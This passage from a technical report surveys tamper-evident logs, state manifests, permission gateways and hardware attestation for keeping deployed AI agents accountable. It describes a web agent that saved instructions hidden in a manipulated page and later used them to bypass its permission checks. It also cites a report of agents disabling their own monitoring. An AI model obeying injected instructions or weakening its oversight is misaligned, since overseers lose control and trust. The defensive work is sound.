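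A checksum of the weights alone would still match. Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing the full graph and keeping a public registry of graph hashes. The OpenSSF library hashes whole files, so it would also detect the change if it happened after signing. But according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out templates and configuration files that can change what the model does.

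Another gap is that the developer's signature on the original weights doesn't cover the quantised file that users run. Quantisation stores weights at lower precision so that a model fits on cheaper hardware, and someone other than the developer often does it. That person can sign the new file, but they could also sign it after tampering with it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantised files. None recorded enough about the software build for an outsider to regenerate the file from the record.

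Companies that serve models over the internet also choose the precision at which they run them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that two hosts offered the same open model, gpt-oss-120b, but only one disclosed its precision, a 4-bit format. Behaviour can also change with adapters, system prompts, and the sampling settings that govern how the software picks each word from the model's probabilities.

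Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that outputs alone cannot reveal which of these layers changed. Suppose the model gives each possible next word *w* the probability P(*w*), and the operator would prefer the probabilities Q(*w*). The serving software can add log(Q(*w*)/P(*w*)) to the model's score for each word. Because probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the scores, the result is

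P(*w*) × Q(*w*)/P(*w*) = Q(*w*)

The method works for any Q that gives zero probability to words the model would never produce. For example, if a shopping assistant's model is equally likely to name either of two brands, adding log 1.6 to the first brand's score and log 0.4 to the second's makes it name the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. A model retrained to have the same preference would answer the same way, so a customer who measured the bias could not tell from it whether the weights had changed.

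### A sufficient state manifest

A state manifest lists the model files and everything else that determines the agent's behaviour. Existing literature already covers much of what it should contain. Liu and Tsai list the inputs to quantisation, and Camargo and Abraham and Bucknall list the layers of a serving system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adds that a record should show who approved each change. A manifest built from these sources would need at least the following fields.

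| Field | What it has to cover |
|---|---|
| Base weights | All shards, the computation graph, tokenizer, configuration and chat template |
| Adapters | Each adapter file, and the order and strength in which the server applies them |
| Quantisation | The file the server loads, its source weights, the recipe, any calibration data and the exact build of the tool |
| Serving code | The software that runs the model and handles its input and output, including settings stored elsewhere |
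| Generation settings | Sampling, reasoning effort, length limits and any adjustment of word scores |
| Instructions | The system prompt as the model receives it, after the software has assembled it |
| Filters and retrieval | Safety classifiers and the document collections the agent searches |
| Routing | Every configuration that can answer under the agent's name, with the rules for choosing between them |
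| Tools, permissions and memory | Tool descriptions, permission rules and a hash of stored memory |

Routing needs a field because one product name can lead to several models. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) points out that service tiers, regional servers and fallback rules can all affect which model responds, and proposes a "route receipt" for each response. A manifest can list the possible routes in advance, but only such a receipt would show a user which route the system took.

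The third entry in the seven-entry log described earlier, where the developer replaces the adapter, might look like this. The agent is fictional and the hashes are shortened.

```
agent:               example-assistant
manifest number:     3
submitted:           2026-12-01 08:00 UTC
takes effect:        2026-12-01 09:00 UTC
previous manifest:   sha256:51c8...
hash method:         SHA-256, 1 GB chunks

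base weights:        sha256:a07e...
adapter:             sha256:e3b9...   (was sha256:7d10...)
quantisation:        sha256:2f64...
serving code:        sha256:c915...
generation settings: temperature 0.7; reasoning effort high;
                     no adjustment of word scores
instructions:        sha256:08ad...
filters:             sha256:b672...
retrieval:           none
routing:             this manifest only
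tools:               sha256:44f1...
permissions:         sha256:d83c...
memory:              sha256:96e0...

reason:              retrained to reduce billing errors
approved by:         release-lead@example.com
signature:           (developer's signature over all the above)
```

Separate fields let a reader see that only the adapter changed. The generation settings are in plain text because they have so few plausible values that anyone could guess the values behind a hash. The retrieval field is marked "none" because a developer who could omit a field might hide a component without making a false statement. The developer submits the entry an hour before the change, so the delay *s* in the formula for detection time is negative.

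These fields would have recorded a change in each of five recent incidents at Anthropic and xAI. Of the three Claude Code changes, the lower reasoning effort would appear under generation settings, the bug that deleted old reasoning under serving code, and the cap on reply length under instructions. The May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt would also appear under instructions. So would the July fault, even though xAI traced it to other code, because the instructions field covers the assembled prompt and not just the file that engineers edit. Neither company attributed any of the five problems to new weights, so a log of weights alone would probably have missed them all.

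Even an accurate manifest would not have identified the Claude Code bug as a bug. Every routine release changes the serving code, so the new hash would have looked like any other. A manifest can also miss changes outside the developer's control. If an agent calls another company's search service, that company can change the results without altering the tool description.

### What developers publish today

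Abraham and Bucknall examined public documentation from nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The figures below for names and changelogs are theirs, and those for prompts come from the Future of Life Institute's survey.

| Notice | Who provides it | Public append-only record? |
|---|---|---|
| Dated or numbered model names | All nine | No. The name contains no hash of the model |
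| A documented version name that users can pin | Five of nine | No. Users rely on the developer's word |
| A changelog | Eight of nine | No. The developer can edit the page |
| System prompts | xAI and Anthropic, of eight | Only in part, for xAI |

The changelogs mostly cover new models and prices. Only three or four developers (both numbers appear in the paper) describe changes in the behaviour of existing models, and two mention changes relevant to safety. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated model version the chatbot was using.

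Where documentation had changed, Abraham and Bucknall used Internet Archive copies from up to a year earlier. Those copies can show that a company edited a page, but only if the archive saved the page both before and after the edit. The company also never signed them.

xAI comes closest to an append-only record because it keeps its prompts in a public code repository. Git, the software behind such repositories, links the versions in a form of hash chain. But xAI can replace the public history, and the repository has no signed tree heads or independent witnesses. It can also be incomplete, as the line missing from it in July 2025 showed. The research group GovAI notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that xAI's risk framework of August 2025 described no measures to prevent unauthorised changes to the system prompt.

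Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one in its published safety evaluation. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version in its evaluations, though some reported results came from other internal versions. *Safety cases we can check together* proposes putting a hash in the model's name, which would at least commit the developer to one set of files.

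Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, already does something similar. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall consider this proof that fixed identifiers are practical, and say an evaluator who saved the hash could later verify that the model was bit-for-bit identical. But an evaluator who sees only the model's answers can't verify this and has to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies.

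## Recording changes to memory and permissions

Permissions and memory, the last two fields of the manifest, change more often than the rest, usually without a developer's involvement. An agent can save several memories in one conversation, and a user can grant or withdraw a permission with a click. A developer who published a new manifest once a day would miss the changes in between. Some recent designs therefore give each agent its own log, and software adds an entry as soon as a permission or memory changes.

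### Sealing memory between sessions

*The Agent Record*, the August 2026 draft from the 1F916 Protocol Project, describes a registry that keeps an append-only log for each agent and ties it to one or more signing keys. Every event in the log contains the hash of the event before it. The registry also builds an RFC 6962 tree over the events and signs a new tree head every five minutes.

The registry never holds the memory itself. The agent's software commits to it with a "seal":

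1. After saving the memory, the software computes its SHA-256 hash.
2. It sends the hash to the registry, which adds it to the agent's log. The software can attach a label naming the memory store and a signature made with the agent's key.
3. At the start of the next session, the software hashes the stored memory again and compares the result with the seal.

Suppose an agent that pays invoices has saved a supplier's account number, and someone with access to the disk replaces it with their own. The memory's hash will no longer match the one in the log, so the software can refuse to load the memory. An outsider who receives a copy of the memory can make the same comparison.

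A seal proves only that the bytes have not changed since the software sealed them. If the agent reads a forged invoice and saves the wrong account number, the software seals the wrong number, and every later comparison passes. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page and saved the instructions hidden in it. The agent later recalled them on other websites, where they bypassed its permission checks. Those instructions would also have passed a seal check. The Agent Record therefore forbids verifiers from presenting a seal as proof that a memory is true, and it advises agent software to treat recalled memory as data, "never as instructions".

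An attacker might also restore last month's memory file, which still matches last month's seal. To catch this, the software has to compare the file with the latest seal for that store.

The operator is harder to guard against. An operator who controls the agent's software can skip the comparison, and one who also holds the agent's key can edit the memory and seal the new version. The log then contains an extra seal, but outsiders cannot tell it from the agent's own. The Agent Record partly addresses this by requiring the registry to record who holds each key, such as the agent, its hosting platform or a household. Verifiers must show this next to every signature they check. The project's claim that its design "removes operator deniability" seems too strong here, because an operator who holds the key can still blame the agent for the edit.

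The log also records changes to the keys. When an owner revokes a stolen key, anyone can later tell whether an event came before or after the revocation, but signatures the thief made before the revocation look exactly like the agent's. An owner who loses every key can recover the agent's identity only through an arrangement logged before the loss, such as a spare key kept offline. The registry may restore access another way, but it must record the restoration as an administrative decision.

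### Four verdicts

The registry can export an agent's history as a file that a customer can check offline. The draft requires the checking software to return one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | What it means |
|---|---|
| Witnessed | Every proof passes, and a witness whose key the customer already had confirms that this tree head extends an earlier one |
| Consistent-unwitnessed | Every proof passes against a registry key the customer already had, but no such witness has confirmed the tree head |
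| Unanchored | Every proof passes, but all the keys came from the file itself |
| Diverged | A proof fails, a key is wrong, a witness refused this tree head, or a witnessed tree head conflicts with the registry's |

The "unanchored" verdict guards against a simple forgery. An attacker can generate a new key, sign an invented history with it, and put the key in the same file, so that all the signatures pass. The project's own software was vulnerable to versions of this attack. Two outside reviewers each found a case in which it checked a signature with a key taken from the file, and the project then found the same fault in the default way of running the program.

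When the project published the draft on 12 August 2026, its registry served a community of more than 600 agents, but the independent verifiers the project wants did not yet exist. The registry shows that the design can run at that size, but the same project wrote the specification, the software and the draft's account of how they perform.

### What a memory entry should contain

To catch a false memory, such as the account number from the forged invoice, someone needs a record of where it came from. Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, propose that an agent's harness keep such records. The harness is all the code that runs between calls to the model, including the code that reads and writes memory. Whenever information moves into memory, out of it, or between other parts of the agent, the harness would add a record to a hash chain that the agent could not edit.

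For the wrong account number, the record might look like this.

| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Identifiers, hashes and trust labels of the text behind the memory | Invoice attached to an email from an unknown sender; untrusted |
| Writer | Whoever or whatever wrote the memory | The model, while sorting email |
| Authority label | How far the memory may guide later actions | Information only; not enough to authorise a payment |
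| Verification result | The checks made before saving, and their results | Source recorded; account number not confirmed |

The authority label addresses a fault called authority collapse. Memory software periodically merges old entries to save space, and it can keep a claim while dropping the limits on its use. For example, "An unverified email gives this account number" might become "This is the supplier's account number". A study that Shah and Kathrotia cite found the fault in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

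The fields are not equally reliable. The harness can record the source and writer without asking a model, but a model has to choose the authority label, and the forged invoice may contain text designed to influence that choice. The source field needs care too, because in another experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a single planted line usually defeated a check that trusted statements of origin inside a tool's output. Tying each output to the call that produced it fixed this weakness. A coding agent can run a test before it saves a lesson, but web and office tasks rarely have such a test, so many entries would have to be marked as unverified.

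Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 runs, half of them with planted faults of six kinds, including false statements of origin, authority collapse and reused approvals. A log of tool calls alone caught 16.7% of the faulty runs, and the full records caught 98.3%. Neither raised a false alarm. When Shah and Kathrotia removed the fields linking each item to its source, the share of faults they could trace to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. They designed both the faults and the records, so the result is little evidence of how well the records would work against an attacker who has studied the system.

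Their design also assumes an honest operator, since it doesn't protect against anyone who can rewrite the stored records. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) proposes a way to relax that assumption without publishing private memories or registering thousands of records a day with an outside service. The operator keeps the log and publishes only signed tree heads, at intervals declared in advance so that a missing one is noticeable. An auditor who later asks for the entries from one afternoon can use the tree heads to check whether the operator has left any out or changed their order. The log holds only hashes, so the operator can erase a memory's text without breaking the log.

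Mih acknowledges that the log does not prove that its entries are true or that the operator has no second, undisclosed log. An operator could record honest-looking memory writes in one log while the agent uses memories from somewhere else.

### What a permission entry should contain

A permission is easier to judge than a memory because somebody either granted it or didn't. But "permission" can refer to several kinds of record, and changing any of them can let the agent do more.

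| Record | What it settles | What the log entry needs |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Whether the agent may do something | Who gave it, to which agent, and when it starts |
| Scope | The limits of the grant | Operations, data, amounts and expiry date |
| Tool list | The programs the agent can call | The version and hash of each tool's definition |
| Delegated credential | Authority passed to another agent or service | The original grant, and whether the recipient may pass it on |
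| Approval setting | Which actions need a person's consent | The rule, its version and who changed it |
| Revocation | The end of a grant | The grant it cancels, and when |

The recorded scope of a permission needs more detail than the name of a tool. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes limits such as read-only access to particular rows of a database. According to an audit that Shah and Kathrotia cite, three agent frameworks controlled which tools an agent could use, but by default none checked the details of each call, so an agent with permission to send email could send it to anyone.

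Audit records often lack the details needed to tell whether an agent's action was permitted. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that AIMS, a draft internet standard, lists seven minimum fields for an audit record but does not require details such as an email's recipient. If an agent was allowed to email only one company's addresses, a record with just those fields could confirm that it sent an email, but not that it stayed within that limit. When researchers replayed existing records of agents' actions through an automatic monitor, it flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because the records lacked approvals and times.

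Changes to approval settings are easy to overlook because they don't formally grant new permissions. But if an agent could already make payments with the customer's consent, removing the consent step gives it far more freedom. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends giving each approval rule a version identifier and checking that the rule in force matches the documented one.

### From request to enforcement

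The last entry in the seven-entry log described earlier gave the agent permission to make payments. A full version of that entry might read as follows, though a public log would have to hide some of these details.

```
agent:            example-assistant
entry:            7
type:             grant
operation:        make a payment
limits:           200 euros per payment; saved payees only
tool definition:  sha256:6be2...
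requested by:     example-assistant
granted by:       customer key sha256:91fd...
may pass on:      no
ask customer:     for any payment above 50 euros
valid:            2026-12-01 to 2027-03-31
signature:        (customer's signature over all the above)
```

Something still has to enforce it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate system from the agent and holds the rules, keys and passwords. The agent has no credentials with which to read or change them. aiAuthZ's gateway keeps its own audit chain. Combined with a public log of grants, it would work like this:

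1. The agent needs to pay an invoice, finds that it lacks permission, and asks the customer.
2. The customer signs the grant. The gateway checks the signature, confirms that the message is recent, and confirms that it hasn't seen it before, so nobody can reuse an old one.
3. The gateway submits the grant to the public log and waits for an inclusion proof.
4. The agent asks the gateway to pay 150 euros to a saved payee.
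5. The gateway finds the logged grant, checks that nobody has revoked it, and compares the request with its limits. Since the amount is above 50 euros, it also asks the customer to confirm. It records its decision before any money moves.
6. If every check passes, the gateway makes the payment with a bank credential that the agent never sees.

Suppose an insider wants the agent to make payments without the customer's knowledge, and adds the permission to the agent's settings but not to the log. The gateway finds no logged grant and refuses the payment. To get the payment through, the insider has to submit a log entry that the customer can find and that carries the customer's signature. As with web certificates, the delay *s* in the formula for detection time cannot be positive.

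A log that software fills in after each action creates no such pressure. The bank accepts the payment whether or not anyone has logged the permission, so the insider leaves the entry out. The customer may eventually notice the missing money, but the log doesn't help them notice, and *s* has no limit.

The gateway's advantage disappears if the agent can bypass it by using its own copy of the bank credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes systems in which a "custodian" alone holds the credentials, checks the grant and carries out the operation. Whoever runs the gateway could also switch off the check, so outsiders need evidence of what software the gateway is running. A thief with the customer's key can still sign a grant that passes every check.

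Zhang's system for personal computers applies the same principle on a single machine. It denies any action that no permission covers. The same component completes actions and writes the log, so the agent cannot complete an action without logging it, or log one without completing it. An agent can delegate only part of its own authority, and rules can require a person's approval before specified actions proceed. Someone with full control of the computer can bypass all of these safeguards.

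The software in *COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (G, 2026) hashes the file of permission rules before the agent's first tool call, checks every call against the rules, and records both allowed and blocked calls. A record of blocked calls could show an agent repeatedly trying to exceed its permissions. But under the recommended procedure, the operator registers the result in a public log only after the run ends. The rules may have constrained the agent, but outsiders had no commitment to them during the run, and a dishonest operator could assemble the whole record afterwards. The rules are also optional, and without them the software allows every call and leaves the hash blank.

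### Revoked grants and reused approvals

Revocation is awkward in an append-only log because the old grant stays in the log, and its inclusion proof still passes after the customer cancels it. The gateway therefore has to check the agent's later entries, up to a recent tree head, for a revocation. If the log signs a tree head every five minutes, the gateway could honour a cancelled grant for about that long, or longer if it loses its connection. Expiry dates limit the damage. They also help with the forgotten credentials that Ding and colleagues warn about, which keep giving an agent access long after the user meant it to end.

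An agent can act on one approval more than once. If it crashes and restarts halfway through a payment, its software may issue a new single-use token for the same approval. Both tokens are valid, so the customer pays twice. Shah and Kathrotia cite research that prevented this by storing a count of how often the agent had used each approval. They recommend including that count in the record of every action so that an auditor can spot the second payment.

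### Permissions that widen without a grant

Some changes expand what an agent can do without altering any permission. Zhang's system, for instance, defines permissions as patterns, such as every file in a folder. When someone moves a payroll file into that folder, the agent gains access to it under the old grant, and a log of permissions would have no new entry.

Remote tools are a more serious case. Suppose a customer lets an agent use another company's calendar tool, and the company later updates the tool to read the customer's contacts too. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes ETDI, a scheme in which the provider signs each version of a tool's definition and declares the permissions it needs. The payment entry above contains the hash of a tool definition for the same reason. If the current definition has a different hash, the gateway can refuse the call until the customer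 approves the new version.

A provider could still sign two definitions with the same version number and show them to different customers. A public log of definitions would expose the conflict, much as Go's log does for software modules. But neither a signature nor a log would reveal that the provider had changed the code behind the tool without changing the definition. The gateway has access only to what it sends to the tool and what comes back. The best protection is to give the tool a credential that works only for the calendar.

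Permissions can also widen when one agent delegates a task to another. Some systems partly prevent this by issuing tokens whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them, so authority cannot grow as it passes from agent to agent. A model may still choose too broad a scope at the start. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also proposes "meta-permissions", which define what an agent may grant to others, because an agent that can do a task well may be a poor judge of whom to trust with it.

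Agents can also mistake routine instructions for permission. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two such cases, reported by OpenAI in October 2026, in which agents weakened their own monitoring. A gateway that required a specific logged grant for any change to monitoring could have blocked these changes, provided the agents had no other way to make them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with.

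A permission log can't show that outsiders have tricked an agent into misusing a permission it properly holds. Security engineers call this kind of misuse the confused deputy problem. If someone uses a forged invoice to trick the agent into paying a saved payee 40 euros, the grant is valid, the amount is within its limits and the permissions haven't changed.

### Registering agents and tools

A company that wants to log grants or tool definitions can use SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a general architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, presents SCITT as a generalisation of Certificate Transparency. Someone signs a statement about a product, and a log service checks the signature, applies its own registration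 policy, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt. The statement can contain a hash in place of a large or sensitive file.

The service must also log its registration policy and apply the latest logged version. A service for agents could have a policy of rejecting any grant that the customer hasn't signed. If it later relaxed that policy, outsiders would see the change. Logging makes issuers accountable for what they sign, though Birkholz and colleagues don't claim that it stops dishonest ones.

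The drafts that build on SCITT cite its architecture inconsistently. According to the IETF working group's status page, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the architecture was published in June 2026 as RFC 9943, and a companion specification for programmers was still in the editing queue that summer. The Agent Record cites the architecture as RFC 9902, but the IETF gave that number to a data model for network routing. Mih's late-August draft still cites the unfinished version that preceded the RFC.

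Agent Name Service (ANS), described by Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, applies SCITT to a public directory of agents. Each agent's name combines a web domain with a version number. Any change to the agent's software or capabilities requires a new version number, certificate and log entry. GoDaddy, the internet company where Courtney works, has built such a registry and says it is in production. According to GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation*, an agent becomes active only once its log entry exists.

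These designs differ in what they record and in what happens when someone leaves out an entry.

| Design | What goes in the log | If the entry is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Record | Memory seals, key changes and signed claims about agents | The agent keeps running, but its owner cannot prove that part of its history |
| SCITT | Any signed statement, including a grant or a tool definition | Nothing, unless other software demands a receipt |
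| ANS | Each declared version of an agent | A client that checks the log can refuse to connect |
| Gateway with a public log | Each grant and revocation | The gateway refuses any action that needs the missing grant |

ANS comes closest to how browsers check certificates, but only the strictest of its three verification levels requires checking the log, and clients can choose a weaker one.

Courtney and colleagues give the example of a supplier whose agent passes a security audit and whose developers then quietly update the model. ANS can show that the supplier never declared a new version, but not that it should have, because the ANS monitoring service compares the agent's internet records and published description with the log, and an undeclared model update changes neither the records nor the description.

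## Tying the log to the agent that is running

Even a flawless log doesn't show what the developer's servers are running. If the servers load a different adapter from the one recorded in entry 3 of the seven-entry log, the inclusion proof for that entry still passes. A customer who wants to know which adapter was used for an answer needs evidence from the machine that generated it.

Remote attestation can help show that the running agent matches the log. It is a hardware-signed statement of which software, and sometimes which weights, a machine has loaded. An app that checks the statement against the log can refuse to send data to an unlogged version of the agent, much as a browser rejects an unlogged certificate.

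### How a machine shows what it has loaded

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area inside a processor. The processor encrypts the memory of programs in this area so that the machine's administrators and other software can't read it. The processor also holds a signing key that the chipmaker certifies. Intel's TDX protects whole virtual machines this way, and NVIDIA offers a similar mode on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run large models.

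A typical exchange has five steps:

1. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a protected register. Software cannot write a value of its choice there. It can only extend the register, so that the new value is H(old value ‖ hash of the next component). The final value, called the measurement, depends on every component and on their order.
2. The software in the protected area creates a key pair and keeps the private key there.
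3. The customer's app sends a nonce, a random number for use only once. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the nonce and the new public key.
4. The app checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate, confirms the nonce, and looks for the measurement in the log.
5. If everything matches, the app encrypts its request so that only the holder of the private key can read it.

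The nonce prevents the developer from replaying an old report. The key prevents the developer from showing a report from an honest machine and sending the question to another one, because the second machine couldn't decrypt it. The report also identifies the processor model and its firmware version, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency. An app could therefore turn away hardware with known flaws.

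Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the app's decision as a formula:

A(B) = VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ L

B is the server's software, m(B) is its measurement and L is the log. The app accepts the server if the report is valid and L contains m(B).

That rule is too weak for a persistent agent because the measurement usually covers only the software that started the machine, while a state manifest also covers adapters, instructions, permissions and memory. The report would also need to include the hash of the current manifest, and the app would need to compare that hash with the agent's latest log entry rather than accept a match with any earlier one.

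The checks take fairly little time. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype that runs the model Llama 3 8B on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, with one combined report for both chips. Its added work on each request takes a single-digit percentage of the GPU's computing time. Producing and checking a report takes longer, so a gateway stores reports for reuse, which reduces the added time to a few milliseconds per request.

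### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has deployed attestation to ordinary consumers. When an iPhone or Mac needs a larger model than it can run itself, it sends the request to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Apple's 2024 overview, *Private Cloud Compute*, describes servers built around Apple chips. Each server, or node, runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for it. A separate processor called the Secure Enclave loads the list of approved code, and nobody can add to the list while the node is running.

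Apple promises to record the measurements of "all code running on PCC" in an append-only log. A user's device encrypts its request only for nodes whose attested measurements match a release in that log. If an insider started a node with unlogged software, that node could not decrypt users' requests.

Apple also promises to publish the software image of every production build within 90 days of the log entry, or when the relevant software updates are available if that is sooner. Outsiders can therefore see at once that Apple has released new server software, but may have to wait up to 90 days to inspect it, which is longer than any of the three Claude Code changes lasted.

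Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, download the images and run them on a Mac. Apple also offers up to $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run unattested code on a node.

All of this depends on the user's device performing the check, and Apple also writes the device's software. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the compiled programs on a Mac and an iPhone. They found that both devices use the PCC protocol and that the component that sends requests also validates the node's attestation. They had to work from compiled programs because Apple releases only part of the source code and outsiders cannot rebuild the binaries from it.

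In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks, including those in which a model uses tools. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the hardware as Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Since Apple no longer makes these machines, it added two protections:

- Components that could leak user data if compromised need attestation from at least two roots of trust, supplied by independent vendors. A root of trust is the built-in hardware and key on which all later checks depend. An attacker who steals one vendor's key still cannot produce a complete set of evidence.
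- Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the PCC fleet. Its stated purpose is to reduce the risk of tampering in the supply chain. The ledger should also make it harder to pass off an outside machine as part of the fleet.

Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview, and that its devices would still trust only software Apple had approved. Husain and Nguyen observe that the extension adds independent hardware roots but also requires users to trust more vendors, firmware and supply chains.

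### Whether Apple's log covers the weights

Apple promises to log code. The 2024 overview says "all code and model assets" have the same integrity protection, which guards the stored files against tampering, but it does not promise a log entry for each new set of weights or adapter. This protection stops an intruder from altering a model, though Apple could still approve a different one.

ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that tracks changes to companies' published terms and documents, dates a later expansion of the official Security Guide to July 2026. The chapter list that ConductAtlas captured includes a chapter on runtime configuration and "cloud-distributed assets", which manage a node's behaviour between boots. So some of what determines a node's behaviour can arrive after the software has started. The chapter description doesn't show whether the log covers these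 assets or whether they include adapters.

Outside researchers have had no easy way to find out which weights are in use. Apple's research tools let them run PCC software with "demonstration models". Dittmar and colleagues found that each request names a model and an adapter, but the names don't prove which weights are running. To check that the model had stayed the same during their experiments, they repeated selected questions and compared the answers.

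They also found a case where the live service did not behave as the published code suggested. Each device holds a signed token showing that it may use PCC, and the public source code includes a check of that signature. When the researchers overwrote the signature with zeros, the service still processed their request, so the check appears to be switched off. A log that covered code but not configuration could miss this kind of difference.

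The public evidence suggests that PCC's log covers code. It should reveal new serving software, including a release with a bug like the one that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning, but it can't be relied on to reveal a new adapter.

Microsoft appears to go further. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), its Azure Confidential AI Inferencing service has a publicly verifiable policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. This covers several fields of the state manifest, but if the policy approves several versions, a customer still needs to know which were used to produce a given response.

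### Meta and Google

Meta uses attested machines for Private Processing, which lets WhatsApp users apply Meta's AI to their messages. The security firm Trail of Bits audited it in 2025, and *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay from that December, summarises the findings. Meta's attestation reports originally contained no nonce from the customer's app, so an attacker who physically extracted a key from one machine could have presented that machine's old report indefinitely. Meta has fixed this. Trail of Bits also rated the lack of reproducible builds as a high-severity problem, since one changed instruction in one program could hide a backdoor. Meta had only partly addressed that by the time of the essay.

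Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on the company's own chips. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed it, spending 20 person-days on the encryption and attestation between its components and another 44 on a group of parts that included its log system, T-Log. Google described outside validation of the design as a first step and promised further transparency and attestation. *OpenPcc*, published in June 2026, says Google had released neither source code nor binaries. Without those, an outsider cannot tell what software a logged measurement represents.

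The companies also differ in how far they vouch for themselves. Apple operates the PCC servers, makes the original chips, and runs both the authority that certifies them and the log. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) noted early on that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. *OpenPcc* makes the same criticism of Apple and Google in its text, but its comparison table lists Google as separating the two roles.

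A company that controls the hardware keys, the log and the customer's app could in principle approve a special version for a few users and show only them a log that lists it. PCC makes this harder by hiding who sent each request. To rule it out, users need a way to confirm that they all see the same log.

### Linking the weights to each answer

Two research designs from autumn 2026 include a hash of the weights in the evidence for a model's work. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes software designed to let several parties run a model over their private data without showing it to one another. The software hashes the weights when it starts and includes that hash in the evidence for each later answer. It batches attestations to reduce overhead, rather than getting a separate hardware signature for each answer.

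Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, apply attestation to agents that use tools. They built KNOX for regulators who want to examine an agent before its release without getting a copy of its weights. It works as follows:

1. A planner model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls the task should need. The software turns the list into a policy.
2. A second model, the executor, carries out the task. A monitor compares each action it proposes with the policy and blocks anything that doesn't match.
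3. The monitor records every allowed or blocked action in a hash chain.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the last hash in the chain and a hash of the record's overall structure.
5. The regulator recomputes both hashes, and checks that the weights hash in each record of a model's output matches the model that the developer claims to have used.

One hardware signature can cover a whole run because the last hash depends on every record before it. In tests with simulated tools that returned placeholder responses, the attestations added less than 1% to the running time.

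Unlike the logs of agent actions described earlier, KNOX ties each recorded action to a particular set of weights and to hardware evidence. A customer could also compare the weights hash with the agent's latest public manifest. The two would differ if the developer had replaced the model without logging the change.

Encryption can also link weights to measured software. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes encrypting a model's weights so that only software with an approved measurement can read them. This protects the model's owner from a thief in the data centre, but it gives the public little protection from the owner, who decides which measurements to approve and presumably has an unencrypted copy of the weights.

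### When the weights change after startup

A measurement taken at startup does not cover anything loaded later. ANSSI notes that a protected program can begin as a small piece of code and then fetch more from encrypted storage, and an agent can load an adapter the same way. Suppose a server hashes its weights when it starts at 8:00, then loads a new adapter at noon. If it keeps reusing the startup hash, as the design by Duddu and He does, its answers at 12:01 will carry genuinely signed but outdated evidence about the old adapter.

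KNOX has a related weakness. Its software installs a new set of restrictions for each user request, such as which files the executor may open. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware report covers the machine's state at launch and doesn't directly show that these restrictions are in place. They suggest adding the restrictions to a register that software can extend while the machine is running.

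The same remedy would work for adapters:

1. The developer logs a manifest with the new adapter's hash and obtains an inclusion proof.
2. The loader, the part of the serving code that reads weights into memory, hashes the adapter and compares it with the manifest.
3. It extends the register, so that the new value is H(old value ‖ hash of the adapter), and only then loads the file.
4. It discards the key that customers were using and creates a new one.
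5. Customers' apps can no longer reach the agent with the old key, so they request a new report and check it against the log.

The register keeps a trace of the new adapter until the machine restarts, even if the developer switches back a minute later. But the scheme works only if the startup measurement includes the loader and outsiders can inspect the loader's code. Otherwise the developer could install a loader that skips the third step.

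Replacing the key is easy to overlook. In *OpenPcc*, each node creates one key at startup and keeps it for as long as it runs. KNOX also creates its signing key at startup. If either system loaded a new adapter without changing the key, customers who had checked the old report would have no reason to check again. A gateway that stores each report and reuses it for an hour could also leave customers unaware of a change for that long, unless it drops the report when the weights change.

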